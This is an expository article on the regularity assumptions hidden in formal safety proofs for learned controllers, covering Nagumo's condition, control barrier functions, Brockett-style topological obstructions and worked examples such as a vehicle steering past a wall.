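# Hidden regularity assumptions in formal safety guarantees for learned controllers

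## What a safety guarantee for a learned controller assumes

A learned controller is a program, usually a neural network, that steers a physical system such as a car, a drone or a robot arm, and that learns its behaviour from data or trial and error instead of following formulas an engineer wrote down. Tests can show that the controller behaved well in the situations tried, while a formal safety guarantee is a mathematical proof that the system will never enter a forbidden state if it starts anywhere in a stated range. Some premises of such a proof are physical and easy to spot, such as that the model of the car is accurate and the brakes work. Others are regularity assumptions, which are conditions on how well behaved a function or a set is, and these tend to appear in a definition a few pages before the theorem. They do no harm for many systems, but they cannot all hold when every safe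 controller must switch abruptly between two actions.

In control theory, the state of a system is the list of numbers that, together with the actions still to come, determines how it will move. *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a car on a race track, whose state has five entries, two for position and one each for heading, speed and turn rate. A policy is a rule that maps the measured state to a control action. Policies are memoryless by default, so the same state always produces the same action. The system and its policy together form the closed loop, written x' = f(x, π(x)), where x' is the rate of change of the state x, f is the dynamics and π is the policy.

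The safe set is the set of states in which the system must remain, or in which a proof shows that it remains. Proofs aim for a safe set that is forward invariant, meaning that no trajectory starting inside it ever leaves. The set of all states in which the car is on the race track is not forward invariant, because it includes states from which a crash is unavoidable. For example, a car one centimetre from the barrier, heading straight at it at 1.5 metres per second with brakes that can slow it by at most 1 metre per second each second, is still on the track but cannot avoid hitting the barrier. The provable set has to exclude such states.

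Researchers build guarantees for learned controllers on this idea in four main ways. One is to add a safety filter, a program that replaces any proposed action that violates the safety condition with the nearest action that satisfies it, and lets other actions through unchanged. (Wang and colleagues also use the name for schemes that switch control to a fallback policy.) If the system starts in the safe set, the filtered system stays there, however bad the learned policy is.

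A certificate is a function whose properties, once checked, prove the closed loop safe or stable. For safety, the function can be zero or greater on the safe set and negative elsewhere, with conditions on its slope that keep trajectories from leaving the set. When nobody can write such a function by hand, researchers train a neural network to represent one. Some enforce the conditions only as training losses over sampled states, as *Control Barrier Functions for Safety-Aware Latent-Space Motion Planning* (2026) describes, while others verify the trained function exactly. The full guarantee needs a check that covers every state, since a condition can hold at all the sampled states and fail between them.

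Network verification analyzes a network after training. A verifier takes a region of inputs and proves a bound on the network's outputs for every input in that region, for instance that the steering command points left whenever an obstacle is close on the right. This bound describes only the network, so to prove something about the vehicle, the verifier has to combine it with a model of the vehicle's dynamics.

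Reinforcement learning trains a policy by trial and error, using rewards, and does not by itself guarantee safety. In its table of methods and their guarantees, *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026) lists "none intrinsic" for model-free reinforcement learning, which learns without a model of the dynamics. Safe reinforcement learning adds constraints, certificates or filters. Its theorems limit how often or how badly the policy violates a constraint, sometimes during training and sometimes only afterwards. According to *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025), the stronger guarantees depend on assumptions about the dynamics, the validity of the certificate, the model error and whether the optimisation problem has a solution.

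### Regularity in pictures

A function is continuous if its output never jumps as its input varies. A thermostat is not continuous, because its output switches from off to on at one temperature. The Lipschitz constant of a function is the largest ratio of change in output to change in input. A policy with Lipschitz constant 3 changes its action by at most 0.3 when the state moves by 0.1. A function with a jump has no Lipschitz constant, and neither do some continuous functions. For the square root, the ratio is 10 between 0 and 0.01, 100 between 0 and 0.0001, and grows without limit as the interval shrinks toward zero. Many theorems assume only that a function is locally Lipschitz, meaning it has a Lipschitz constant near each point but may not have one for the whole space.

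The other terms describe sets. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it, as in a disc but not a crescent. A set is connected if it is in one piece, unlike a pair of islands. A set is contractible if it can shrink continuously to a point within itself. A crescent is contractible, but a ring is not, because it has a hole. Every non-empty convex set is contractible and every contractible set is connected, so convexity is the strongest of these assumptions. They apply to sets of actions as well as places. If the only safe actions in front of a tree are steering hard left and hard right, the safe-action set (the actions that keep the system safe from that state) consists of two separate points, and their average steers straight ahead into the tree.

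### Nagumo's condition and the solutions it misses

Nobody can compute every trajectory of a closed loop, so many safety proofs rely on a condition that the mathematician Mitio Nagumo published in 1942, which needs checking only on the boundary of the safe set. If the velocity at every boundary point is directed inwards or along the boundary, the system should not be able to leave the set. When the safe set consists of the states where some function h is non-negative, and h has a non-zero slope at the boundary, the condition simplifies to checking that h is not decreasing over time wherever it equals zero.

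Nagumo's condition alone does not guarantee that every trajectory stays in the set. Suppose the system is x' = √|x| and the set is x ≤ 0. The boundary is the single point x = 0, where the velocity is zero, so it does not point outwards and the condition holds. One trajectory from x = 0 stays there forever. But x(t) = t²/4 also starts at 0 and satisfies the equation, since its rate of change, t/2, equals √(t²/4), and this trajectory leaves the set at once. Cortés (2009) points out in *Discontinuous Dynamical Systems* that there are infinitely many more, because the system can stay at zero for any length of time and then leave. Starting deeper inside the set does not prevent this. From x = −1, the solution x(t) = −(1 − t/2)² reaches zero at time 2, and by time 4 the system may be at x = 1.

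Nagumo's paper already drew the distinction. In Menner and Lavretsky's English version (2024), *Translation of Nagumo's Foundational Work on Barrier Functions*, Theorem 1 shows only that the boundary condition keeps at least one solution in the set, a property control theorists now call weak forward invariance. Theorem 6 extends the result to all solutions by adding a Lipschitz-type bound. Under this bound, the velocity at a point outside the set may differ from the velocity at the nearest point of the set by at most K times the distance between them. To see why this is enough, let d be the distance between the set and a trajectory that has just left it. The velocity at the nearest point of the set does not point outwards, so only the difference between the two velocities can increase d, and d grows at a rate of at most K·d. Since d starts at zero, this limit keeps it at zero. In the square-root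 system, d grows at the rate √d, which for any K exceeds K·d when d is small enough, so the argument fails.

So the bound that matters lies outside the set, in a region that a boundary check does not cover. Maghenem and Sanfelice (2019) draw this conclusion from a two-dimensional version of the same system in *Sufficient conditions for forward invariance and contractivity in hybrid inclusions*.

The usual remedy is to assume that the closed loop is locally Lipschitz, which guarantees exactly one solution from each starting state. Solutions can be unique without this assumption. For example, Cortés shows that there is one solution from every starting state for a system that moves right at speed 1 when x is negative, moves left at speed 1 when x is positive, and rests at zero, even though its velocity jumps at zero. Without a Lipschitz constant, the standard proof no longer applies, but the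 system may or may not be safe.

Papers differ in how visibly they state the premise. *Safe Control Synthesis via Input Constrained Control Barrier Functions* (2021) lists unique solutions as an assumption of Nagumo's theorem. *Control Barrier Functions* (Ames, Coogan and colleagues, 2019), a survey of one of the main families of certificates, omits this assumption when it states the theorem in its historical introduction, and brings in Lipschitz conditions only when it sets up its own control system.

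### A vehicle, a wall and two ways round

A small steering problem shows what these conditions leave open. A vehicle moves in the plane, where x is now its forward position and y its sideways position. Its forward speed is fixed at x' = 1, and the policy chooses only the sideways speed, y' = u, with |u| ≤ 1. The vehicle starts at x = 0 with y anywhere from −1 to 1. A wall at x = 1 covers |y| < 0.5, and the run ends there. The vehicle reaches x = 1 at time 1, when y must be at least 0.5 or at most −0.5 to avoid the wall.

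Every start has a safe steering plan. From a start y₀ ≥ 0, holding u = 1 brings the vehicle to y₀ + 1, at least 0.5 clear of the wall's edge. From y₀ < 0, holding u = −1 does the same on the other side. A vehicle that starts at y₀ = 0 can use either plan, and holding u = 0.5 would just get it past.

The vehicle does not have to commit immediately, either. At forward position x it has 1 − x units of time left, so it can move sideways by at most 1 − x, and a safe plan still exists exactly when |y| + (1 − x) ≥ 0.5. The states that violate this inequality fill a triangle with its tip at (0.5, 0) and its base on the wall. The rest of the strip between x = 0 and x = 1 is the largest possible safe set. For systems with a choice of action, Wang and colleagues state Nagumo's condition as a requirement that each boundary point have some action whose velocity does not point out of the safe set. The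 triangle's edges meet this condition because u = 1 carries the vehicle exactly along the upper edge and u = −1 carries it along the lower edge. At the tip, both of these actions work but nothing between them does, so the safe-action set is {−1, 1}, which is neither convex nor connected.

The rule "u = 1 if y ≥ 0, otherwise u = −1" gets the vehicle past the wall from every starting state, but its output jumps at y = 0. Nothing so far shows that a continuous policy could do as well. For the related task of bringing a system to rest at a point, Brockett's theorem rules out continuous policies for a class of systems, including some where a workable plan exists from each starting state.

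### Where an assumption sits and what its failure does

In the steering example, the dynamics are extremely regular and the difficulty lies entirely with the policy. It therefore matters whether an assumption is about the dynamics, the policy, the certificate or one of the sets. Wang and colleagues assume that f is Lipschitz in the state for each fixed action. This gives a unique trajectory for a fixed schedule of actions over time, but not for the closed loop, because a jump in π can make f(x, π(x)) jump.

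The main theorem in the survey by Ames and colleagues uses a control barrier function (CBF), a function that is non-negative exactly on the safe set and for which some available action can always limit how fast it decreases. The theorem covers any policy that picks such actions, provided the policy is also Lipschitz continuous. The CBF must be continuously differentiable, so that its slope exists everywhere and varies without jumps, and the slope must not be zero on the boundary of the safe set. The converse theorem, which derives a CBF from a safe policy, also requires the safe set to be closed and bounded.

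When an assumption fails, the check may be unsound, meaning that it can accept an unsafe system. *Characterizing Safety* (Konda, Ames and Coogan, 2019) gives a simple example. The system x' = −1 moves left at constant speed, so it leaves the set x ≥ 0. That set can be described as h(x) ≥ 0 with h(x) = x³. Along a trajectory, h changes at the rate −3x², which is zero at x = 0, so h is not falling at the boundary and the system passes the test. This happens because the slope of x³ is zero at x = 0. With h(x) = x, the system correctly fails. Ames and colleagues acknowledge that an earlier paper with their main theorem did not explicitly state that the slope must be non-zero, although its proof depended on it.

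A theorem can also be correct but vacuous, when nothing in the case at hand can satisfy its premises. *Continuity and Boundedness of Minimum-Norm CBF-Safe Controllers* (Alyaseen, Atanasov and Cortés, 2023) gives a system with position x₁ and velocity x₂ in which x₁' = x₂ and x₂' = x₂²u, so the control has less effect as the vehicle slows down. The safe set is the disc x₁² + x₂² ≤ 1. At a boundary point with positive velocity, the vehicle stays inside only if u ≤ −x₁/x₂². Near the point (1, 0), this requires an action of about −100 at velocity 0.1 and about −10,000 at velocity 0.01, and the required magnitude grows without limit as the velocity approaches zero. No bounded policy can meet this requirement, and hence no continuous one can, so a theorem about "any Lipschitz continuous" safe policy applies to no policy for this system. Similarly, *On the Converse Safety Problem for Differential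 Inclusions* (2022) describes starting sets and unsafe sets for which no continuously differentiable barrier function exists to certify safety, unless the function may vary with time.

Finally, an assumption can hold with a constant so large that the check takes too much computation. Suppose a verifier must show that a quantity g, with known Lipschitz constant L, is non-negative throughout a box with sides of length 2, where distance is the largest difference in any coordinate. It is enough to check that g ≥ ε on a grid of points 2ε/L apart, because every other point in the box lies within ε/L of a grid point. The grid needs about L/ε points per dimension. With ε = 0.1 and L = 2, that is 20 points per dimension, or 3.2 million for a five-dimensional state like that of the race car. Replacing the jump in the steering rule with a steep ramp, from u = −1 to u = 1 over a width of 0.001, makes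 the policy continuous, with a Lipschitz constant of 2,000. If g has the same constant, the five-dimensional grid needs about 3 × 10²¹ points.

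## Safe sets that no continuous policy can protect

A policy stabilises a point if every trajectory that starts close enough to the point stays close and converges to it. By Brockett's theorem, published in 1983, a continuous policy can do this only if the velocities f(x, u) that the system can produce near the point include every sufficiently small vector. This condition involves only the system, so an engineer can check it before designing or training a policy.

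When the state is a single number, the condition follows from the intermediate value theorem, as Sontag explains in *Stability and Stabilization*. A policy that stabilises the system at x = 0 must move it right from some point left of the target, say with velocity 0.2 at x = −0.1, and left from some point right of the target, say with velocity −0.2 at x = 0.1. If the closed loop's velocity is continuous in x, it takes every value from 0.2 to −0.2 between these points, so the system must be able to produce all of these velocities.

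The system x' = u with |u| = 1 fails the test because it can move at speed 1 in either direction but never at speed 0.5. Jongeneel, Scolamiero and Johansson (2026), in *On Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability*, use it to show that failing the test may matter little in practice. The rule "u = −1 if x is positive, u = 1 if x is negative" brings the system to zero from any starting point, and its only defect is a discontinuity at zero. The two available actions, −1 and 1, are the same two that remained safe at the tip of the triangle in the steering example.

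In higher dimensions, we can replace the intermediate value theorem with the fact that a continuous vector field on a solid ball is zero somewhere inside if it points inwards everywhere on the surface. A policy that stabilises a point produces such a field, because the point has arbitrarily small regions around it that are enough like balls for this fact to apply, with velocities that point inwards everywhere on the boundary. If we subtract the same short enough vector z from every velocity, the vectors on the boundary still point inwards, so the difference is zero at some state inside. The velocity at that state equals z, so the system can produce z.

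Brockett assumed that the policy was continuously differentiable. Kvalheim (2023) reports in *Relationships Between Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilizability* that Jerzy Zabczyk later showed Brockett's condition still applies if the closed loop is only continuous with unique trajectories. Making the policy rougher but still continuous therefore does not avoid the condition.

### Systems that can go anywhere, but not in every direction

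Brockett's own example is the nonholonomic integrator, which has three state variables and two actions:

x₁' = u₁, x₂' = u₂, x₃' = x₂u₁ − x₁u₂.

A nonholonomic system cannot move in certain directions at a given moment, although it can still reach the states that lie in those directions. A velocity of (0, 0, ε) changes x₃ alone, so the first two equations require u₁ = u₂ = 0, and the third then gives x₃' = 0. No state and action produce (0, 0, ε) for nonzero ε, so no continuous policy stabilises any point of this system.

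The system can still get from any state to any other. Moving x₁ and x₂ clockwise round a closed loop returns them to their starting values and raises x₃ by twice the loop's area. Going round the other way lowers x₃ by the same amount. The example therefore disproved the conjecture that a system with a reasonable form of local controllability must have a stabilising policy. *Necessary Conditions for Feedback Stabilization and Safety* (Kvalheim and Koditschek, 2021) says this conjecture was often repeated at the time.

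Many wheeled robots have the same difficulty. The standard model is the unicycle, with position (x, y), heading θ, forward speed u and turn rate v:

x' = u cos θ, y' = u sin θ, θ' = v.

The robot can drive and turn but cannot slide sideways. Sontag illustrates the same equations with a shopping cart. If the cart stands directly to one side of its target, it can turn either clockwise or anticlockwise and then drive there, but the policy has to switch between the two directions at some state.

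### From a point to a safe set

A safe set is usually much larger than a point, and its shape affects whether the argument about arrows still works. On a flat ring, arrows can circulate round the hole while pointing slightly into the ring at both edges, and none needs to have length zero. The Euler characteristic distinguishes the ring from the disc. For a flat shape divided into triangles, it is the number of corners minus the number of edges plus the number of faces. One triangle gives 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and so does a disc. Each hole subtracts 1, so a ring has Euler characteristic 0 and a disc with n holes has 1 − n. A solid ball has 1. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem implies that if a bounded set with a smooth boundary has a non-zero Euler characteristic, every continuous field of arrows that points inwards on the boundary is zero somewhere inside.

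Kvalheim and Koditschek use this theorem to extend Brockett's condition from points to any compact (closed and bounded) set with a non-zero Euler characteristic. They also let the test vector vary from state to state, and call the resulting continuous vector field an adversary. If a policy stabilises the set, then every sufficiently small adversary defined near the set must match, at some state, a velocity that the system can produce there. To rule out such a policy, it is enough to find arbitrarily small adversaries that the system cannot match anywhere.

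Their safety theorem follows from their stabilisation theorem. It concerns strict invariance, which means that a trajectory starting anywhere in the set, including on its boundary, is in the interior at every later time. A bounded set with this property contains a smaller set to which the trajectories converge, and the two sets have the same Euler characteristic. The system must therefore pass the stabilisation theorem's test on the safe set too.

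Kvalheim and Koditschek apply the theorem to a unicycle robot that films an experiment at the origin. Its fixed camera has a viewing angle of 180 degrees, so the robot must face within 90 degrees of the origin. It must also stay between a minimum and a maximum distance from the origin and avoid n obstacles in between, where n is at least 1. Turning the robot on the spot until it faces the origin continuously shrinks the set of permitted states onto a disc with n + 1 holes, one around the origin and one for each obstacle, so the set has Euler characteristic −n. The adversary is a slow sideways slide, with velocity ε(sin θ, −cos θ, 0). The robot cannot slide sideways at any speed, so no policy that gives a continuous closed loop with unique trajectories makes the set strictly invariant. A neural network with the usual activation functions is such a policy, so training cannot make it succeed.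 Without obstacles, the Euler characteristic would be 0 and the theorem would be inconclusive.

Safety does not require strict invariance, however. A unicycle with u = v = 0 never moves, so it never hits an obstacle or turns its camera away, and this policy is constant and therefore continuous. This does not contradict the theorem, because a robot that starts on the boundary stays there and never enters the interior. The theorem rules out a continuous policy that always moves the robot away from the boundary of the safe set.

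### Four steps from a policy to a missing action

Control barrier functions (CBFs) do not always require strict invariance. *Topological Obstructions to the Existence of Control Barrier Functions* (de Sa and Ames, 2026) covers both the strict and the non-strict versions. It assumes that the CBF h is smooth and has a non-zero gradient on the boundary of its safe set C, and that C is compact with a non-zero Euler characteristic. The CBF condition is h' ≥ −α(h), where h' is the rate of change of h along the trajectory and α is a continuous increasing function with α(0) = 0. On the boundary, where h = 0, this becomes h' ≥ 0, which is Nagumo's condition.

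The argument has four steps.

1. Suppose that some policy π satisfies the CBF condition and gives a continuous closed-loop velocity f(x, π(x)).
2. Choose a continuous vector field Z such that the difference f(x, π(x)) − Z(x) points inwards or along the boundary at every boundary state.
3. Conclude that this difference is zero at some state x in the set.
4. Read off the action u = π(x), which gives f(x, u) = Z(x) at that state.

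If no state and action satisfy the last equation, the policy cannot exist. The Poincaré–Hopf theorem applies to arrows that point strictly inwards, so the third step needs a small addition. De Sa and Ames add a small inward push to the field, find a zero, and repeat with ever smaller pushes. Because the set is compact, the zeros accumulate at some state in it, and the original field is zero there.

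The choice of Z depends on which version of the CBF condition the policy satisfies.

| Version | Condition on the policy | Fields Z that the system must match at some state | Where the match must occur |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-strict CBF | h' ≥ −α(h) on C | Every continuous Z that points outwards or along the boundary of C | In C |
| CBF on a neighbourhood | h' ≥ −α(h) on C and at states just outside it | Every sufficiently small continuous Z | In any chosen neighbourhood of C |
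| Strict CBF | h' > −α(h) on C | Every sufficiently small continuous Z | In C |

Under the non-strict condition, the velocity may run along the boundary, and subtracting even a tiny inward vector would then make it point outwards. Z must therefore point outwards or along the boundary, but it can be any size. Under the strict condition, h is rising everywhere on the boundary. Because the boundary is compact, the velocity's inward component has a positive minimum, and subtracting any field shorter than that minimum leaves the velocity pointing inwards.

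The neighbourhood version leads to nearly the same conclusion, except that the matching state may lie slightly outside C. Just outside C, h is negative and −α(h) is positive, so the condition requires h to increase. De Sa and Ames expand C slightly into a set of the same shape, on whose boundary the velocity points strictly inwards. This version is the natural requirement in practice because a system pushed slightly out of the safe set comes back.

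De Sa and Ames require the closed loop to be continuous but, unlike Kvalheim and Koditschek, do not assume unique trajectories. For one class of systems, they can rule out a strict CBF as well as a continuous safe policy. In these systems, the velocity is a term that does not depend on the actions plus a sum of terms proportional to them, and the actions can be arbitrarily large. If such a system has a strict CBF, each state has an action that satisfies the CBF condition with some margin, so the same action also works at nearby states. Averaging these actions with weights that vary smoothly from state to state gives a smooth policy, which also satisfies the condition because h' changes in proportion to the action. A smooth safe policy therefore exists whenever there is a strict CBF, so a system that fails the test has no strict CBF for that set.

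The averaging works only if the average of two permitted actions is also permitted and the CBF is strict, which provides the necessary margin. With a non-strict CBF, there may be no continuous policy even when every action is allowed, as in the example from Alyaseen and colleagues where the required action grows without limit.

### The unit disc, with and without weak actions

De Sa and Ames illustrate the non-strict case with the system x' = x + u, where x and u are vectors in the plane and the safe set is the unit disc, |x| ≤ 1. Without control, the state would move away from the centre at a speed equal to its distance from the centre. The controller can push in any direction, but always with strength |u| = 1.

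The function h = 1 − |x|² is a CBF on the disc. Under the action u = −x/|x|, which pushes straight towards the centre, h changes at the rate 2|x|(1 − |x|), which is never negative on the disc. The distance r from the centre obeys r' = r − 1. A state at r = 0.5 reaches the centre after about 0.69 units of time, and a state on the rim stays where it is. At r = 1.01, the state drifts outwards at speed 0.01 even under the strongest inward push. So h is not a CBF on any neighbourhood of the disc, and only the non-strict theorem applies.

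Suppose that a continuous policy π satisfies the CBF condition, and choose Z(x) = x, which points straight outwards on the rim. Subtracting Z from the velocity x + π(x) leaves π(x). By the third step, π(x) must be zero somewhere in the disc, which is impossible because every permitted action has length 1. So no continuous policy satisfies the condition for this safe set, whichever CBF describes it.

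Counting the action's turns also shows that the policy must jump. On the rim, only the action u = −x keeps the state from leaving, so the action makes one full turn as x goes once round the rim. On a very small circle about the centre, a continuous policy hardly changes its action, so the action makes no full turns. If the policy were continuous everywhere, the number of turns would vary continuously as the circle shrinks. But the number of turns is always whole, so it cannot go from one to zero without a jump in the policy.

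The rule u = −x/|x| puts the jump at the centre, as far from the rim as possible. Jongeneel and colleagues point out that the disc is safe under this rule. They set the action to zero at the centre. The constraint |u| = 1 does not strictly allow this, but they rely on Filippov's definition of a solution, in which the velocity at a jump may be an average of the velocities around it. A computer that updates the action every 0.01 units of time would overshoot the centre by about 0.01 at most. The system is therefore safe under a policy with one harmless jump, but a theorem that assumes a continuous safe policy is vacuous for it.

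Suppose the controller may also push less hard, so that |u| ≤ 1. The policy u = −x is then permitted everywhere in the disc. It is continuous, with Lipschitz constant 1, and it keeps the disc invariant because x' = 0, so every state stays where it is. The maximum push is still 1, which the rim requires with either set of actions. The larger set only adds averages of the original actions, such as the zero action halfway between a push to the left and a push to the right.

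All of these averages are necessary. Suppose we remove a single action c with |c| < 1 from the filled disc of actions, and let Z(x) = x + c. This field still points outwards on the rim, because x·(x + c) = 1 + x·c is positive there. Matching it would require x + u = x + c, so u would have to be the missing action c. So for any set of actions that contains the unit circle and lies within the disc, a continuous safe policy exists exactly when the set is convex.

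### A satellite that can hold still but cannot always turn back

De Sa and Ames's second example is a satellite whose state is its orientation. Its two actions are the rates of rotation about two axes fixed in its body, axes 1 and 2. It cannot rotate directly about axis 3, but it can produce such a rotation in stages. If it turns 90 degrees about axis 1, 20 degrees about axis 2, and then back 90 degrees about axis 1, it ends up rotated 20 degrees about axis 3.

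The test field is a slow rotation about axis 3. The satellite cannot match this rotation at any orientation, however slow it is, so no safe set with a smooth boundary and a non-zero Euler characteristic has a strict CBF. No continuous policy satisfies the condition of any CBF defined on a neighbourhood of such a set.

Suppose the satellite must stay within 10 degrees of a target orientation. This safe set has the shape of a solid ball, with Euler characteristic 1. When the satellite reaches the boundary by turning 10 degrees about axis 3, the available rotations, about axes 1 and 2, only move it along the boundary. A strict CBF requires an action that makes h rise there, but none exists. The theorem implies that changing the shape of the set does not help unless its Euler characteristic becomes zero.

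The satellite can still stay safe by doing nothing. With both actions at zero, it keeps its orientation, so h' is zero and the non-strict condition holds throughout the safe set. The non-strict theorem can never exclude a system that can stand still at every state. If Z points outwards or along the boundary, −Z points inwards or along it, so Z is zero at some state, and standing still there matches Z. The obstruction appears only when the policy must also correct deviations. For example, if a disturbance turns the satellite to 10.5 degrees, doing nothing leaves it there.

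Kvalheim and Koditschek study a version in which two thrusters apply torques and the state also includes the angular velocity. Doing nothing then no longer reliably keeps the satellite safe, because a satellite that is already turning keeps turning. They again prove that no locally Lipschitz policy can make a bounded set with a non-zero Euler characteristic strictly invariant.

### Systems that pass the tests and still fail

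Brockett's test can rule out a continuous policy but cannot prove that one exists. The simplest counterexample from Jongeneel and colleagues is x' = x in the plane, with no control. The velocities near the origin include every small vector, so the system passes the test, yet every trajectory that starts elsewhere moves away from the origin.

Kvalheim and Koditschek show that their test is stronger than Brockett's even for a single point, because their adversaries can vary from state to state. But they also give a system that their test misses, x' = x² − y² and y' = 2xy. Along one loop around the origin, this system's velocity makes two full turns, whereas a velocity field that stabilises a point in the plane makes one. Jean-Michel Coron's condition detects the difference because it in effect counts these turns.

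Coron's condition has gaps as well. Christopherson and Jafari (2026), in *A Refinement in Čech Cohomology of Coron's Necessary Condition*, repeat Coron's own example of a system that meets it but has no continuous stabilising policy:

x₁' = x₃²(x₁ − x₂), x₂' = x₃²(x₂ − x₃), x₃' = u.

When x₃ = 0, only x₃ can change. Near the origin, the policy must therefore choose a non-zero u everywhere on that plane except at the origin, or the system would get stuck short of its target. If u is continuous, it has the same sign throughout that part of the plane. If that sign is positive, a trajectory near the origin can never cross from positive x₃ to negative x₃. If x₃ starts positive and x₂ starts negative, x₂ therefore keeps falling, away from zero. If u is negative on the plane, the same argument works with the signs reversed.

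When the Euler characteristic is zero, the theorems of Kvalheim and Koditschek and of de Sa and Ames do not apply, and a continuous policy may well exist. Jongeneel and colleagues stabilise a circle in a slightly modified nonholonomic integrator, and their policy also works for the original. With r² = x₁² + x₂², the policy is

u₁ = −x₂x₃ − x₁(r² − 1), u₂ = x₁x₃ − x₂(r² − 1).

Under this policy, x₃' = −r²x₃, so x₃ shrinks towards zero, while r approaches 1. The only exceptions are states with x₁ = x₂ = 0, which do not move. This smooth policy makes a solid doughnut around the circle strictly invariant, even though the system still cannot produce the velocity (0, 0, ε). No continuous policy with unique trajectories can make a solid ball strictly invariant.

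Other tests can sometimes rule out policies when the Euler characteristic is zero. Kvalheim (2022), in *Obstructions to Asymptotic Stabilization*, proves that any two velocity fields that stabilise the same set can be deformed into each other near the set without becoming zero outside it. We can therefore test a system by comparing the velocities it can produce with a field known to stabilise the set. Kvalheim uses this test to rule out a policy for the centre line of a Möbius band. But the test cannot distinguish a loop that attracts nearby trajectories from one that repels them if the system travels round both in the same direction.

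None of these theorems apply to the steering example, because the vehicle's forward speed is always 1. Its velocity is therefore never zero, and no policy, continuous or not, could keep it in a bounded set forever. The guarantee has to cover only one unit of time, and whether a continuous policy can steer past the wall in that time has to be determined separately.

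## Steering past an obstacle: where continuous policies fail, and how often

In the steering example, every continuous policy drives the vehicle into the wall from some start. The wall spans y = −0.5 to y = 0.5, the outermost starts are y = −1 and y = 1, and the vehicle can move sideways by at most 1 before it reaches the wall. A vehicle that starts at y = 1 therefore arrives at 0 or above, and one that starts at y = −1 arrives at 0 or below. If the policy has a Lipschitz constant, the arrival position varies continuously with the starting position, so some start leads to y = 0, the middle of the wall. Starts close to that one also lead to the wall, because they arrive at nearly the same place.

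Letting the policy depend on time does not help. The vehicle's forward position x equals the elapsed time, so a policy that uses x can already act differently at different times. A continuous policy that updates its action every 0.01 units of time and holds it in between also fails, because each update still takes nearby vehicles to nearby positions. A continuous recurrent network, which carries an internal memory from one step to the next, fails for the same reason if its memory always starts from the same value.

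A policy can also be continuous without being Lipschitz, and then several trajectories may leave the same start, but at least one trajectory still hits the wall. We can approximate the policy arbitrarily closely by Lipschitz policies, each of which has a trajectory that ends at y = 0. None of these trajectories moves sideways faster than 1, so a sequence of them converges to a trajectory of the original policy, which also ends at y = 0. One example is u = 2√y for y ≥ 0 and −2√|y| for y < 0, clipped to [−1, 1]. With this policy, the vehicle clears the wall by at least 0.25 from every start except y = 0. From y = 0, it may veer off to either side at any moment or drive straight into the wall.

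The argument depends on how far the vehicle can move sideways before it reaches the wall. Taking positive y as left, a vehicle that starts above 0.5 cannot pass on the right, and one that starts below −0.5 cannot pass on the left. If every start were at −0.5 or above, the constant policy u = 1 would take the vehicle past the left-hand edge each time. The same policy would work for the original starts if the wall stood at x = 1.5, because a vehicle starting at −1 would then reach 0.5 just in time. That vehicle would cross the road unnecessarily, since it could also miss the wall by driving straight ahead.

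### Loops round an obstacle

In *Policy Bifurcation in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Zou, Lyu and colleagues (2024) prove more general results by following loops of starting states instead of a line. From every starting state, the policy must keep the system out of a forbidden region and have it in a goal region at a fixed time T. They assume the dynamics and the policy are Lipschitz.

They call a set "contractible" if every loop in it can shrink to a point without entering the forbidden region, even if the loop has to leave the set. The standard definition instead requires the whole set to shrink to a point within itself. A ring of starting positions in an empty part of a room meets their definition but not the standard one, because each loop can shrink across the middle of the ring. The same is true of the surface of a ball, where every loop can shrink to a point but the surface as a whole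 cannot do so within itself.

Their central lemma is that if every loop in the goal region can shrink to a point, then so can every loop of state-time pairs that the system visits under a Lipschitz policy meeting both requirements. Each point on such a loop can move forward along its own trajectory until time T. The loop stays unbroken because nearby points stay near each other, and it avoids the forbidden region because every trajectory is safe. At time T the loop lies in the goal region, where it can shrink to a point.

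The suboptimality theorem applies this lemma to the best trajectories from each start. Suppose an obstacle stands in the middle of a road, and the shortest way round it is on the left for some vehicles and on the right for others. Going forward along a left-hand trajectory, across the goal region, back along a right-hand trajectory, and across the starting line forms a loop around the obstacle. The loop cannot shrink to a point without crossing the obstacle, so no continuous policy produces both trajectories. A continuous policy can still be safe if it sends every vehicle round the same side, but some of them then take a detour. In the steering example, the limit on sideways speed rules out the detour, so the lemma gives the same result as the intermediate value theorem if we extend the run to a connected goal region behind the wall.

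The infeasibility theorem applies when the set of starting states contains a loop that cannot be shrunk to a point without crossing the obstacle, while every loop in the goal region can be. For example, suppose a cleaning robot must reach its dock within ten minutes from anywhere in a room with a pillar. The possible starts include a ring around the pillar. A continuous policy would have to move this ring to the dock without breaking it, which is like trying to take a rubber band off a post without lifting it. No continuous policy can therefore succeed from every start, however fast the robot moves.

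This theorem does not cover the steering example, where the starting positions form a line segment and so contain no loop around the wall. It also does not cover a drone that can start anywhere on a sphere around a ball-shaped obstacle, because every loop on the sphere can be shrunk to a point. A continuous policy is still impossible for the drone, and the same proof shows this if we follow the whole sphere instead of a loop.

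The theorem by Zou and colleagues rules out a continuous policy that is both safe and on time from every start. This is weaker than their description of the result, which is that continuous policies inevitably violate safety constraints for some starts. A robot that can brake may stop in front of the pillar, where it is safe but never reaches the dock. The vehicle in the steering example cannot stop, so its failure has to be a collision.

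### Earlier results in robotics

Zou and colleagues also say they are the first to identify the mechanism that makes a discontinuous policy necessary. They may be the first within safe reinforcement learning, but robotics researchers described the underlying obstruction more than thirty years earlier.

In the late 1980s, Daniel Koditschek and Elon Rimon studied robots that move downhill on an artificial landscape, with the target at the lowest point and the edges of the obstacles at the highest. Koditschek explored the limits of this approach in *Exact robot navigation by means of potential functions* (1987). In *Exact robot navigation using cost functions* (1988), Rimon and Koditschek stated that topological obstructions rule out any smooth vector field that takes every starting point to the target. They instead constructed landscapes they called navigation functions, whose only low point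 is the target. A robot that follows one avoids every obstacle and reaches the target from all starting points except a set of zero area.

The Poincaré–Hopf theorem explains why some starts must fail. It concerns the number of turns the velocity arrow makes along a small loop round each stationary point. If the arrows point inwards on the boundary of a flat region, these numbers add up to the region's Euler characteristic. A target that attracts the robot from all sides contributes 1, but a disc with one obstacle has Euler characteristic 0, so there must be another stationary point that contributes −1. This is typically a saddle behind the obstacle, like a mountain pass. A robot that starts exactly on the curve leading to the saddle stops there.

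Rimon and Koditschek (1990), in *Exact robot navigation in geometrically complicated but topologically simple spaces*, extended the method to more complicated obstacles. They noted that their robot reaches the target from almost all starts and that no smooth, time-independent controller can do better. *Feedback-Based Mobile Robot Navigation in 3-D Environments Using Artificial Potential Functions* (2026) still describes the guarantee as safe arrival from "almost any initial configuration".

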